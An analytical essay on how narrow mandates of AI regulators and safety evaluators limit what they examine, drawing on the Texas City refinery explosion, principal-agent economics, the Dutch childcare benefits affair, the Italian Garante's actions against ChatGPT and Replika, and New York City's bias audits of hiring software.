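# How single-harm mandates narrow what AI oversight bodies and safety evaluations examine

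## What a mandate is and how it narrows an examination

AI systems sort job applications, flag benefit claims for fraud checks, write software and talk with very large numbers of people. The bodies that examine them for harm include public regulators that can fine a company and government institutes that test new models but cannot stop a release. The companies that build the models also run their own tests, and several legislatures have listed the risks those companies must look for. Most of these arrangements began by focusing on one kind of harm, such as misuse of personal data, unfair hiring, or help for someone trying to make a biological weapon.

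Starting with a single harm was usually sensible, since a narrow mandate is easier to staff and explain. But a general-purpose system such as a chatbot can do harm in many ways, and an examiner who looks hard for one can pass the system without checking for another. It is harder than it looks to tell how often that happens and whether a wider mandate would have helped, partly because people confuse what a body may examine with what it does examine.

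### The terms

A body's mandate is what a law, a government or the body's own published policy instructs or empowers it to examine. Scope is what one evaluation, audit or investigation covers, and it can be much narrower than the mandate. For example, a restaurant inspector with authority over the whole building may check only the fridges on one visit.

Coverage is the share of the harms a system can plausibly cause that are examined by at least one competent body, counting all the examiners together. If a system could cause ten harms and three bodies all examine the same two, coverage is 20%, and adding a fourth body that examines those two doesn't change it. Nobody can calculate coverage exactly for a real system, because nobody has the full list of harms, but one can often tell whether it has gone up or down.

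Legible harms, meaning those that are easy to define, measure and attribute to a cause, attract examiners more easily than others. But a harm's legibility is a poor guide to how bad it is. A leak of medical records is legible because investigators can count the records and trace the server. If a person slowly stops trusting their own judgement after a year of asking a chatbot what to do, that harm is much less legible, though it may be worse.

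The terms for the examinations themselves are even less settled, but *Audit Cards* (2025) offers a usable distinction between evaluations and audits. An evaluation assesses what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what risks follow. It may be a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with a score), red-teaming (testers try to provoke bad behaviour), a user study, or an uplift study, which measures how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. An audit is the formal process around such evaluations, carried out systematically by an organisation rather than by a few individuals testing a model on their own initiative.

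*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) uses "audit" differently. It distinguishes narrow audits, in which outsiders probe a system's behaviour without the provider's permission, from broad ones, which need the developer's cooperation. "Narrow" refers to access here, so a narrow audit could still look for many harms. The paper also treats an audit's scope as fixing the baseline for judging a system, which may be ethical, legal or technical. Two auditors can therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same product and both be right by their own baseline.

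*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the auditing literature, contrasts AI auditing with auditing in aerospace, which is highly structured. AI auditing developed without clear mandates, so its scope and rigour vary widely. The European Union's AI Act calls for audits but, according to the review, offers little guidance on where in a system they should happen, who should take part or which qualities they should assess. Readers therefore learn very little from a certificate that says a system was audited unless they know what the audit covered.

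A safety framework is an AI company's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and which thresholds, or levels of model ability, require added safeguards. It is a mandate that the company writes for itself. The company also conducts most of the examination and sells the model being examined, so it controls more of the process, from setting the mandate to judging the results, than a regulator normally would.

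### From the law to the published report

An examination can narrow at many steps, starting with the law that creates the oversight body. Suppose legislators create a chatbot regulator after a wave of online fraud and direct it to protect users from physical and financial harm. The law omits emotional dependence because the drafters were thinking about fraud, though nobody argued against covering it. A harm omitted this early is hard to add back, because the staff have neither the power nor the budget to look for it.

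The work programme then sets which parts of the mandate get attention this year. *Discretionary Authority and Prioritizing in Government Agencies* (Schinkel, Tóth and Tuinstra, 2014) models an agency head who controls part of the budget and uses it to reward staff for picking up cases. The head cares about the benefit to society and also about the agency's public image, which depends partly on high-profile cases. Our regulator has a head like this. Investment scams are in the newspapers, so the regulator examines them this year and postpones work on wrong advice about medicine doses, even though such advice falls squarely under "physical harm".

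Then the staff choose tests. They write 1,000 questions that a scam victim might ask and check whether the chatbot answers each one safely. Each question is a single message, because single messages are quick to score. This test cannot detect a fraud that works through two weeks of friendly conversation, however many questions the staff add.

The metric is the share of safe answers. Suppose 950 of 1,000 questions are written in the language of adults, and the chatbot answers all of them safely. The other 50 are written in the language of teenagers, and it answers only 10 of those safely. The overall score is 96%, but the score on the teenagers' questions is 20%. The regulator has chosen to compute only the overall score, which is correct but hides the failures on teenagers' questions.

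The regulator then applies a threshold. It acts when a score falls below 95%, so in this case it does nothing. A threshold is useful to an enforcer because it turns a matter of degree into a yes or a no, but it also means that every passing score leads to the same result, which is no action. Finally, the regulator publishes a report. The technical annex describes the 1,000 questions, but the summary has only one line, which states that the chatbot met the standard for user protection. A minister who reads only the summary will reasonably take this to cover medicine doses, long conversations and teenagers.

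If each of the six steps (law, work programme, tests, metric, threshold, report) kept 90% of the harms that reached it, and the losses were random, about 53% of the harms would remain at the end. The losses probably aren't random. A legible harm tends to pass every step for the same reason, so the share that remains may well be higher than 53%. But nearly all the lost harms would then be illegible ones, which is more worrying than random loss.

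Only one of the six steps is the mandate in the strict sense. Even if legislators rewrote the imaginary law to cover every injury to a chatbot's users, the regulator could still leave the teenagers out at any of the other five steps.

### Texas City

A good figure on one kind of safety can hide a bad one on another. A well-documented example is BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, where explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured 180 on 23 March 2005. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) reports that the plant's recordable injury rate before the explosion was a third of the industry average, even though three workers had died there in 2004.

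Injury rates mostly count slips, falls and vehicle accidents. Process safety, which means keeping flammable material inside the equipment, got worse between 2002 and 2004, as escapes of material rose from 399 to 607 a year. Because falls are much more common than explosions, the injury figure changed every month while the explosion figure stayed at zero. The causes also differ, so precautions against injuries, such as seat belts, do not stop a corroded valve from leaking.

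The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, found that BP had treated improving injury rates as evidence that process safety was acceptable at its US refineries. The company's audits concentrated on legal compliance, and managers combined the figures before passing them up, so senior executives no longer saw formal results for each refinery. According to the Board, BP executives had considered intervening at Texas City but held back because injury rates had improved. Federal workplace safety inspectors also relied on injury data. They had a process safety rule to enforce, but they carried out no planned comprehensive inspections at any oil refinery between 1995 and the explosion.

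### Why effort follows the measured task

The Board reports that until 2003 the bonus formula at Texas City counted how promptly staff closed out process safety problems. The closure rate fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, and the plant's process safety manager linked the fall to the change in the formula.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard account of why this happens. It opens with the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to drill the basics and drop whatever the test leaves out, such as curiosity and clear writing. In older models of incentives, an employee had one task, so the only issue was how hard the employee worked. With two tasks, pay also affects how the employee divides attention between them.

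The model runs as follows. An agent (the teacher, say) chooses how much effort to put into two tasks, $t_1$ and $t_2$, at a private cost $C(t_1,t_2)$. The principal, who employs the agent, receives a benefit $B(t_1,t_2)$ but can observe only a noisy measure of the first task, and pays a fixed sum plus a rate $\alpha_1$ for each unit of that measure. The agent adds effort to a task until the reward for a little more just equals its cost. If the best outcome involves some effort on both tasks, the best rate is

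$$\alpha_1=\frac{B_1-B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1+r\sigma_1^2\left(C_{11}-C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the benefits of a little more effort on each task, $r$ is the agent's dislike of risk and $\sigma_1^2$ is the noise in the measure. The $C$ terms with double subscripts describe how the cost of extra effort rises. The key term is $C_{12}$, the amount by which effort on one task raises the cost of extra effort on the other. When the tasks compete for the same hours, $C_{12}$ is positive, and the top line becomes the gain on the measured task minus the damage to the unmeasured one. With enough competition, the right reward for the measured task falls to zero, even if the measure is perfectly accurate.

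A starker result of theirs concerns a homeowner who hires a builder and cares about both workmanship, which a contract can't measure, and finishing on time, which it can. If the job is worthless without the workmanship, the best contract pays a flat fee with no bonus for punctuality, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. The result assumes that people will do a certain amount of decent work without extra pay, which seems true of most builders and may be true of most inspectors.

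The model has an exception when $C_{12}$ is negative, because effort on one task then makes the other easier, and rewarding the measured task helps both. Some AI testing is surely like this. A team that gets early access to an AI model to test for one danger could use the same access to test for others. But testing time before a release is limited, and hours spent on one harm can't be spent on another, so competition between tasks seems the more natural assumption.

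AI testers are rewarded with credit, such as compliance with a law, a line in a published report or a bigger budget next year, rather than a commission for each danger they find. Suppose a team has ten days to test a model for two harms, A and B, and the benefit from each is the square root of the days spent on it. An even split yields √5 + √5, or about 4.47. If the team gets credit only for A, it spends all ten days on A, which yields √10, or about 3.16. The benefit is 29% lower for the same amount of work.

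Moving one day back to B raises the total to 4.00 and recovers nearly two thirds of the loss, because the first day on B adds 1 and the tenth day on A added only 0.16. If the square root is even roughly right, examining a neglected harm briefly is very useful.

The square root is an assumption about how quickly extra days become less useful, and it may be far from right. If every day were as useful as the one before, ignoring B would not reduce the total value of the testing. If a tester needed a full week on a harm to learn anything about it, a team that spread ten days over eight harms would learn nothing about any of them.

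### The case for specialists

There is a substantial economics literature against giving every examiner a broad mandate and credit for everything it covers, although the discussion so far seems to support doing so.

Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II*, study government officials who are motivated by their reputations, which is closer to how regulators work than piece-rate pay is. In their model, pursuing several missions weakens an agency's incentives, especially when the missions are "fuzzy", meaning that outsiders can't tell which of them the agency is really pursuing. Agencies with several missions also have less autonomy, and specialisation strengthens officials' incentives.

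Tirole (2023) argues in *Socially Responsible Agencies* that adding tasks typically reduces an agency's total effort, not just its effort per task. He also argues that an agency with a narrow mandate is easier to hold accountable, because its managers cannot excuse a poor result on one goal by pointing to their focus on another. Tirole draws on the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that a clear mission builds a culture, attracts experts, and gives an agency good reason to refuse tasks that compete with its core work.

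Tirole also describes a risk of "mission substitution". If legislators add a mission without adding money, the agency has to take resources from something, and when the new mission is dear to politicians who influence the leadership's careers, the old mission pays. For anyone who hopes to widen coverage by lengthening a mandate, this is an awkward possibility. The agency has more on its list than before and may examine no more than before, having swapped one narrow focus for another. (How agencies with several goals have behaved in practice is a separate matter from what the models predict.)

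Holmstrom and Milgrom reach a similar conclusion from a model in which an employer can divide many small tasks between two workers. The employer does best by giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the hard-to-measure tasks to the other, with no task shared between them. The employer can then reward the measurable work strongly without drawing anyone away from the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom add that such a division isn't always possible, since a worker on piece rates can always work faster by taking less care. Some AI harms may also be hard to divide. A chatbot's tendency to agree with people and its bad medical advice could be a single behaviour, and two specialists might each see half of it.

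In the ten-day example, suppose that specialising doubles a team's effectiveness. A specialist who spends all ten days on A then scores 2 × √10, or 6.32, which beats the 4.47 of a generalist who splits the time evenly, even though B gets no attention. Specialising has to raise effectiveness by only 41% to break even. The specialist's advantage depends partly on treating the two harms as equally important. If B counts as twice as serious as A, the generalist scores 6.71 and comes out ahead.

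If two specialists split the same ten days, with one spending five days on A and the other five on B, together they yield 8.94, twice the generalist's total and well above the lone specialist's. This assumes that setting up a second team is free and that each specialist stays just as sharp on half the time, so the true advantage would be smaller. Still, the loss in these sums comes from leaving B unexamined. Narrow examiners are fine, even preferable, as long as there are enough of them examining different harms. Whether every serious harm has an examiner matters much more than how broad each examiner's work is.

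Specialist examiners cover only the harms that whoever hired them knew about, so someone has to keep a list of harms. Tirole grants that unforeseen circumstances are a valid objection to narrow missions, and gives the example of a central bank that improvises in a banking crisis while politicians are deadlocked. The objection seems unusually strong for AI, since a new model can bring a kind of harm that nobody listed the year before. Tirole also notes that the objection no longer applies to problems such as climate change and inequality, which are not unforeseen anymore. Once people know about a harm, leaving it without an examiner is a decision that somebody could reverse.

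### Three explanations for a missed harm

When an examiner misses a harm, then, the narrowness of its mandate is one suspect among several. Before blaming it, one should ask which of three descriptions fits:

- The harm was another body's job. Some other body with power to act had a mandate to examine it.
- The harm was unassigned. No body with power to act had a mandate to examine it.
- The harm was inside the examiner's own mandate, and the examiner looked at it poorly or not at all.

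The federal inspectors at Texas City fit the last description. They had a process safety rule and the authority to enforce it, but the Chemical Safety Board judged that their agency had too few inspectors with the right training and no sensible way of choosing which plants to visit. A wider mandate would not have fixed either problem. Much of the later improvement came from better measurement. Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board marks 20th anniversary of Texas City refinery explosion* reports that, twenty years later, the Board counted the tracking of safety performance indicators among the industry's advances.

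Tirole gives an example of a harm that was another body's job. German carmakers agreed among themselves not to meet European limits on nitrogen oxides from diesel engines, and in 2021 the European Commission pursued them as a cartel. Tirole thinks the result was right but the process was bizarre. Competition authorities exist to protect consumers, and the car buyers had gained from the agreement, since smaller tanks for the exhaust-cleaning fluid left more room in the boot. Pollution was the responsibility of environment ministries, which had failed to enforce the standards. If the competition authority had missed the scheme, its mandate would not have been at fault. The example also shows that learning another body was responsible for a harm is little reassurance, because that body may not have been looking for it.

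When a harm is unassigned, the gap in mandates is enough by itself to cause the damage, so a wider mandate or a new specialist body could help directly. It is easier to claim that a harm is unassigned than to show it. Inaction isn't proof, because a body with an adequate mandate may have failed to act, so one has to read the laws and policies. A university group may examine a harm and publish alarming papers on it, but the harm remains unassigned if nobody with the power to order changes has been instructed to examine it.

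Real cases will overlap these categories. Two bodies may each have a claim to a harm and each assume that the other is handling it, which is Tirole's worry that "All being accountable may mean that no-one is." Each can then point to the other's mandate as covering the harm. Hindsight also makes cases harder to classify. After a scandal, any harm looks like one that a competent drafter would have listed, so it matters when people could first have named the harm and whether the body had already settled its work programme by then.

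## Two data protection cases: Dutch childcare benefits and ChatGPT in Italy

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, no European country had a chatbot regulator, but every EU country had a data protection authority. These authorities enforce the law on personal data and can block a service or fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. They were among the first public bodies to act against chatbots, and they had to act under a mandate that covers only personal data.

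One could argue that a data protection mandate isn't narrow, because AI systems run on data about people, so whoever polices the data polices more or less everything. The Dutch childcare benefits affair and the Italian actions against ChatGPT and Replika, a companion chatbot, are good tests of that argument because in each case an authority pushed the law quite far and we can see roughly where it stopped.

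### What a data protection authority can ask

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. If a company runs a chatbot that helps people fill in their tax returns, the data protection authority can ask for the company's legal basis for each use of people's data. The GDPR offers six, including consent, a contract with the user, and "legitimate interest", which roughly means a good reason that outweighs the intrusion. The authority can also ask whether the company told people clearly what it does with their data, whether the data are correct and secure, and whether the company reported any serious leak within 72 hours. Children's data need special care. If a computer alone makes a decision with serious effects, such as refusing a refund, the person affected can usually insist on a human review.

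Some vaguer duties matter more for AI. Under the rule of data minimisation, a company may use only the data it needs. It must also build safeguards that suit the risks to people's "rights and freedoms". That phrase isn't limited to privacy, so an inventive lawyer could argue that it covers many other harms.

But all of these questions arise only when personal data are involved. Suppose a chatbot tells a forager that a death cap is safe to eat. The accuracy rule covers only facts about identifiable people, so the company may have broken no data protection rule. If the same chatbot falsely states that a named forager has a conviction for poisoning, the rule applies. The authority can therefore act on the false conviction but not on the mushroom advice, which could kill someone. Likewise, if a chatbot helps someone build a weapon, the victims' personal data are not involved.

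### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and recovers it if they turn out not to have qualified. From 2013 it used a risk-scoring model, trained on past claims, to help choose which new claims to check. An official manually checked the claims with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the official received no explanation of the score. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

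The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, began investigating the benefits office's use of nationality in 2019, after press reports, and published its findings in July 2020. It found three breaches. The office had kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities long after it needed them, and still held them for about 1.4 million people in May 2018. It had also used nationality in the risk model and in searches for organised fraud. The regulator called the practice unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021. In April 2022 it fined the tax authority another €3.7 million over a blacklist of about 270,000 people whom officials had linked to possible fraud, often on weak grounds.

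A privacy mandate can therefore cover discrimination, at least when the discrimination relies on a data field that an inspector can find. This supports the view that data protection is broad in scope.

*Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee's report of December 2020, examined what happened to families after an official had picked them out. It described a rule of all-or-nothing repayment. A family that received €12,000 in a year and could not prove that it had paid €400 of its own share of the childcare bill had to repay the whole €12,000. Officials also refused a normal payment plan to parents they judged to have acted with intent or gross negligence. The committee blamed ministers and officials, but also the legislature, which had passed a law with very little room for hardship, and the administrative courts, which had upheld the harsh reading of it for years. The highest administrative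 court abandoned that reading only in October 2019. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

Early estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, but by 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 as victims. The €2.75 million fine equals about €70 per recognised victim. One part of the state paid it to another, so none of it went to the parents. The government's basic compensation payment was €30,000.

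A privacy mandate could have covered the nationality input, the old nationality records, the blacklist and perhaps the unexplained scores, but not the repayment rule, which is what ruined people. If the authority had forced the office to remove nationality from the model in 2013, a parent with a missing receipt would still have owed the full €12,000. Fewer of the victims might have been foreign nationals, but the total would not necessarily have fallen, because the office would presumably have filled its quota of checks with other families. Many of the worst-hit families came to the office's notice because it suspected their childcare agency, not because of a risk score.

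Was a narrow mandate to blame, then? I would be a stretch to say so.

The use of nationality fell within the data protection authority's mandate from the start, but the authority got to it six years late. Ministers, legislators and judges were responsible for the repayment rule, and all of them had the power to change it. The National Ombudsman had the widest mandate of the bodies involved, covering any improper conduct by a public body. It criticised the tax authority's treatment of 232 families in August 2017, two years before the data protection authority started its investigation, but it could only make recommendations and had no power to stop the harm.

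### ChatGPT in Italy: the block and the fine

The Italian case began on 20 March 2023, when a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats. The bug may also have exposed names, email addresses and the last four digits of payment cards. It affected at most about 440 Italian users. Ten days later the Italian data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there.

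By then the leak was a minor part of the case. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that later imposed the fine, lists the wider concerns behind the block. OpenAI had not told people it was using their data and had no evident legal basis for training its models on that data. ChatGPT made false statements about people. It also had no age check, although OpenAI's minimum age was 13, so children might receive answers unsuited to their development. This concern about the chatbot's effect on children was part of the case from the first week.

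On 11 April the Garante offered to lift the block if OpenAI met nine conditions. Six dealt with privacy notices, the legal basis for training, and tools for objecting to the use of data or correcting it. Another required a publicity campaign to tell Italians about their rights. The last two required an immediate "age gate" that asked users how old they were and a plan for proper age verification by the end of September. None of the nine required OpenAI to test how ChatGPT answers people in distress, including children.

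OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions, and ChatGPT was soon available again in Italy. New users had to give a date of birth. The service turned away anyone who gave an age under 13 and asked older teenagers to confirm that a parent had agreed. In September OpenAI told the Garante that it had chosen an outside firm, Yoti, to verify ages from identity documents or estimate them from a selfie with an average error of 1.79 years.

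For the publicity campaign, OpenAI arranged a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer, bought space in two papers and offered to make a video. The Garante complained that OpenAI had not agreed any of this with it and that the campaign would reach too few people.

The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million on 2 November 2024 and announced the fine that December. The amount was 1.58% of OpenAI's worldwide turnover for 2023.

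| Alleged breach | What the Garante decided | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| No legal basis identified before training began | Breach | €9 million for the first three together |
| Inadequate information to users and non-users | Breach | |
| No age checks | Breach | |
| Leak not reported to the Garante | Breach, of low gravity | €320,000 |
| Publicity campaign not carried out as ordered | Breach | €5.68 million |
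| False statements about people | No decision; file sent to Ireland | None |

More than a third of the fine was for a botched publicity campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and, according to SecurityWeek, said it was nearly 20 times the company's Italian revenue for the period.

Only one complaint in the table, the one about false statements, concerns the content of ChatGPT's answers, and the Garante never ruled on it. The Garante reasoned that OpenAI was still working on accuracy, so any breach was ongoing, and that an ongoing breach fell to the Irish authority once OpenAI had an Irish base. Even this complaint covered only errors about people. In a typical case, the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik complained to the Polish authority that ChatGPT had invented details of his biography.

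People later accused chatbots of encouraging self-harm, feeding delusions and making lonely users dependent on them. In the table, only the age checks are even loosely related to those harms, and only for children.

### The Rome judgment

On 18 March 2026 a judge in Rome annulled the whole decision. PPC Land (2026) dates the judge's reasons to 28 May. OpenAI had raised ten grounds of appeal. The judge accepted the first, that the Garante was the wrong authority, and did not examine the other nine (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The annulment therefore did not depend on whether OpenAI broke the law.

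Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a base in the EU answers mainly to the authority of the country where that base is, even for what it does to people elsewhere in the Union. A company without an EU base can face every national authority separately. OpenAI had none when it launched ChatGPT. It set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, and the Irish Data Protection Commission formally recognised it on 15 February 2024. The Garante had opened its formal proceedings less than three weeks before that recognition, and it issued the fine almost nine months after it.

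The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before the Irish recognition, and it had sent the continuing ones to Dublin. The judge disagreed, relying mostly on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority if the company acquires an EU base before the final decision. The Garante pointed out that the opinion describes itself as "mainly" about continuing breaches, but the judge replied that "mainly" does not mean "only". The judge also objected that the Garante's distinction would force a court to examine the merits of a case before it knew which authority was entitled to bring it. Other national authorities had already sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

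Lawyers disagree about what happens to those files. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) argues that the case has only moved to the Irish authority, which will presumably deal with the alleged breaches. Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), doubt that it can. They argue that a lead authority's power comes from the company's base in its country, and this conduct ended before any such base existed, so removing the Garante may leave no authority able to act on it.

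Under the 2019 opinion, the transferred case should continue before the new authority, which gives the reassuring view some support. But the leak fits that view poorly, because OpenAI's 72 hours for reporting it ran out on about 23 March 2023, the day before OpenAI set up its Irish company. It is hard to see how a regulator could acquire the power to punish a failure to report when the deadline passed before the company it supervises existed. Christakis and Monga think the EU's Court of Justice may need to rule on the point, and the Rome judgment is only a first-instance decision by a single judge.

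If they are right, the alleged launch breaches have become an unassigned harm, even though an authority had spent 19 months investigating them. The subject of the Garante's mandate did not cause this, because under the same one-stop shop the Garante would have lost in the same way even if Italian law had put it in charge of every harm a chatbot can do.

Christakis and Monga also worry that other companies could copy the sequence. About a dozen European authorities are investigating DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot company with no EU base. If DeepSeek set up an EU base a month before the first fine, all the pending cases would fail under the Rome court's reasoning.

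Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), written the day after the ruling, notes that no other European authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch. The fine that the court struck down had been Europe's only formal response to the launch.

### How far the law stretches

The Garante's treatment of age checks shows how an authority can use data protection law against a harm that the law does not name. The GDPR has no general rule that websites must check their users' ages, so the Garante argued from contract law. OpenAI relied on its contract with each user as the legal basis for providing the service, and its terms required a parent's permission for users under 18. Without an age check, OpenAI could not know which users needed that permission, so it could not show that the contracts were valid and therefore that it was handling the data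 lawfully.

The argument is ingenious and may well be right, but its conclusion is that OpenAI must find out how old its users are. Nothing in it requires OpenAI to improve ChatGPT's answers, even though the original worry was that children would receive unsuitable ones.

The action against Replika went further. The Garante blocked the chatbot on 2 February 2023, almost two months before it blocked ChatGPT. Replika's maker, the American company Luka, presented it as a way to improve mood and calm anxiety, and users could set it up as a friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. Luka asked new users only for a name, email address and gender. Replika kept chatting with users who made clear that they were children, and its replies could be sexually explicit.

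Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) bases its legal argument on data minimisation. Luka said that its chatbot, Replika, was for adults. A service for adults does not need data about children, so every child's conversation was more data than Luka needed. The Garante cited reports of self-harm linked to the chatbot as evidence of how serious the breach was. It fined Luka €5 million, according to Garante Privacy's May 2025 press release *AI*, and Luka has appealed.

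Read without the legal context, the argument is very odd. A chatbot has sexual conversations with children, and the objection is that the company collected too much data. Lawyers reason like this when they have one statute and a problem that the statute was not written for. (American prosecutors famously jailed Al Capone for tax evasion, and few people complained that it was the wrong charge.)

One can defend the method by its results, which are considerable. Cross-Border Data Forum credits the block of ChatGPT with producing, within weeks, a proper privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check in a product with a huge number of users. Luka shut off Replika in Italy, added an age gate, and promised that the chatbot would not have sexual conversations with Italian users when the service returned. That promise changes what the chatbot says, which the nine conditions for ChatGPT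 hardly touched. In Ireland, talks with the data protection authority led Meta to pause AI training on Europeans' public posts for almost a year, and a court application led X to stop using such posts to train its chatbot, Grok.

Most of these results came from speed. The Garante's emergency orders took effect within days, while the OpenAI fine took 19 months and then fell. Even the Rome judgment leaves room for emergency action, since Tribunale di Roma lists urgent provisional measures among the exceptions to the one-stop shop. If I were designing—

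or, more to the point, if a legislature were designing—a chatbot regulator from scratch, the power to act within days would probably be worth more than a higher ceiling on fines.

In April 2025, more than two years after the block, the Garante tested Replika's age checks again and found them easy to get around. Children who had lied about their date of birth to get in could later enter the real one and keep their accounts. Replika was supposed to make users it had refused wait 24 hours before trying again, but they could avoid the wait by opening a private browser window and entering another email address. If users said outright that they were under 18, the app asked them to confirm that they were over 18. Users could flag an unsuitable reply, but the Garante could not find out what Luka did with the flags.

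All these tests check who can access Replika, not how often it gives its users a harmful reply. If Luka fixed every fault, Replika would talk only to adults, some of them anxious or suicidal. The minimisation argument would no longer apply, because Luka does need adults' data to run a service for adults. When the Garante opened the case, it was worried about fragile people of any age. Along with the fine, it announced a new inquiry into how Luka handles personal data when training the model.

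The pattern continued in July 2026, when the Garante fined the owner of Character.AI €158,000, as Reuters' *Italy privacy watchdog fines Character.AI owner over age-check failures* reports. Users of the platform, including minors, chat with invented characters. The Garante ordered better age checks and a working waiting period after a refusal, according to Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati*. It also required minors' accounts to be private by default, which limits which strangers can see a teenager's profile but doesn't affect what a character tells the teenager.

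Age checks now seem well established in data protection law. *Age Verification and Data Reuse* (2026), a survey of European trends by the law firm Legance, warns companies that failing to check users' ages can breach data protection law as well as online safety rules.

A bolder reading of the GDPR would cover harmful chatbot replies. When someone tells a chatbot about their despair, the company processes highly personal data to produce the reply. If the reply encourages self-harm, one can argue that the harm comes from the processing, and that the duty to guard against risks to "rights and freedoms" covers it. An authority that accepted this argument could order a company to test its chatbot's replies to people in crisis, whatever their age. The argument is stronger than it first appears, but no court has endorsed it, and the Rome judge did not examine even the simpler argument about age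 checks.

It would also turn data protection authorities into regulators of nearly everything people type into a computer, and it still wouldn't help the forager with the death cap. The legal scholar Nadezhda Purtova warned of a similar problem in *The Law of Everything* (2018), arguing that a law with such heavy duties cannot work well once almost all information counts as personal data. The authorities would need psychologists and people who know how to test language models, on budgets meant for privacy work. Tirole's worry about mission substitution applies here, since each new task would compete with work on leaks, blacklists and unlawful databases, which no other regulator is likely to take on.

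Data protection law can temporarily substitute for other mandates, and in early 2023 it was much better than nothing. It works best when the harm comes from the use of a particular data field, such as nationality in the Dutch model, or when the remedy is mostly to keep some people from using a system. It works poorly when the harm is in the content of an answer, and it cannot fix a harsh statute.

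### Their role under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which has applied in stages since 2025, gives data protection authorities a defined but limited role. Where the Act classes a use of AI in policing, migration, the courts or elections as high-risk, each government must appoint either its data protection authority or an equally independent body to supervise it. For other high-risk uses, the authorities that protect fundamental rights, which generally include the data protection authority, can demand the documents the Act requires companies to keep. If those documents do not show whether someone's rights are at risk, these authorities can ask the main supervisor to arrange a test of the system.

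A model that helps decide who keeps a public benefit would probably count as high-risk, so the Dutch authority could in principle see its documentation before a scandal. The rules for such models were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months. The Commission itself supervises the makers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT.

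The two countries have given their data protection authorities different roles in overseeing AI. Since 2023 the Dutch authority has coordinated the oversight of algorithms across the country's regulators, a role the government created after the benefits affair. Italy passed an AI law in September 2025 that gave the main supervisory role to its national cybersecurity agency and left the Garante with its existing powers over personal data. The EU's AI Act bans systems that exploit people's age or disability to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. That ban is much closer to the original complaint about Replika than data minimisation is, but Italy did not choose the Garante to lead its enforcement.

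## New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which the City Council passed in November 2021, was the first law anywhere to require independent bias audits of commercial AI tools. A bias audit tests whether a tool selects or scores groups of people at different rates. While the Garante had to apply a general law on personal data to chatbots, New York City wrote its law specifically for bias in hiring software, and the city's rules specify the calculations an auditor must do.

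New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers and employment agencies that use an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion in the city. The city's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which collects the statute, the rules and the official guidance, sets out three duties. An independent auditor must have tested the tool within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will use the tool and what the tool will assess. A first violation carries a penalty of up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500, and each day of unaudited use counts as a separate violation.

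The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023. The department covers a wide range of issues. For example, it proposed penalties for unaudited hiring tools and for selling foie gras in the same notice.

### The impact ratio

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give a simple example. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rate is 0.5 for men and 0.4 for women. The auditor then computes an impact ratio for each group:

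$$\text{impact ratio}=\frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

The ratio is 0.5/0.5, or 1, for men and 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, for women. The auditor repeats the calculation for seven categories of race and ethnicity, and again for combinations such as Black women.

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group, though it doesn't prove that the employer broke the law. The ratio for women in the example is exactly 0.8. It would have been 0.78 if the software had advanced only 39 of them.

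Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.3 has complied with this law once it posts the figure, although other laws against discrimination still apply. One of the city's model audits, for an imaginary tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", gives Asian women a ratio of 0.33, based on only 12 women, three of whom scored above the median. The drafters were relying on publicity to make applicants avoid biased tools and employers want better numbers.

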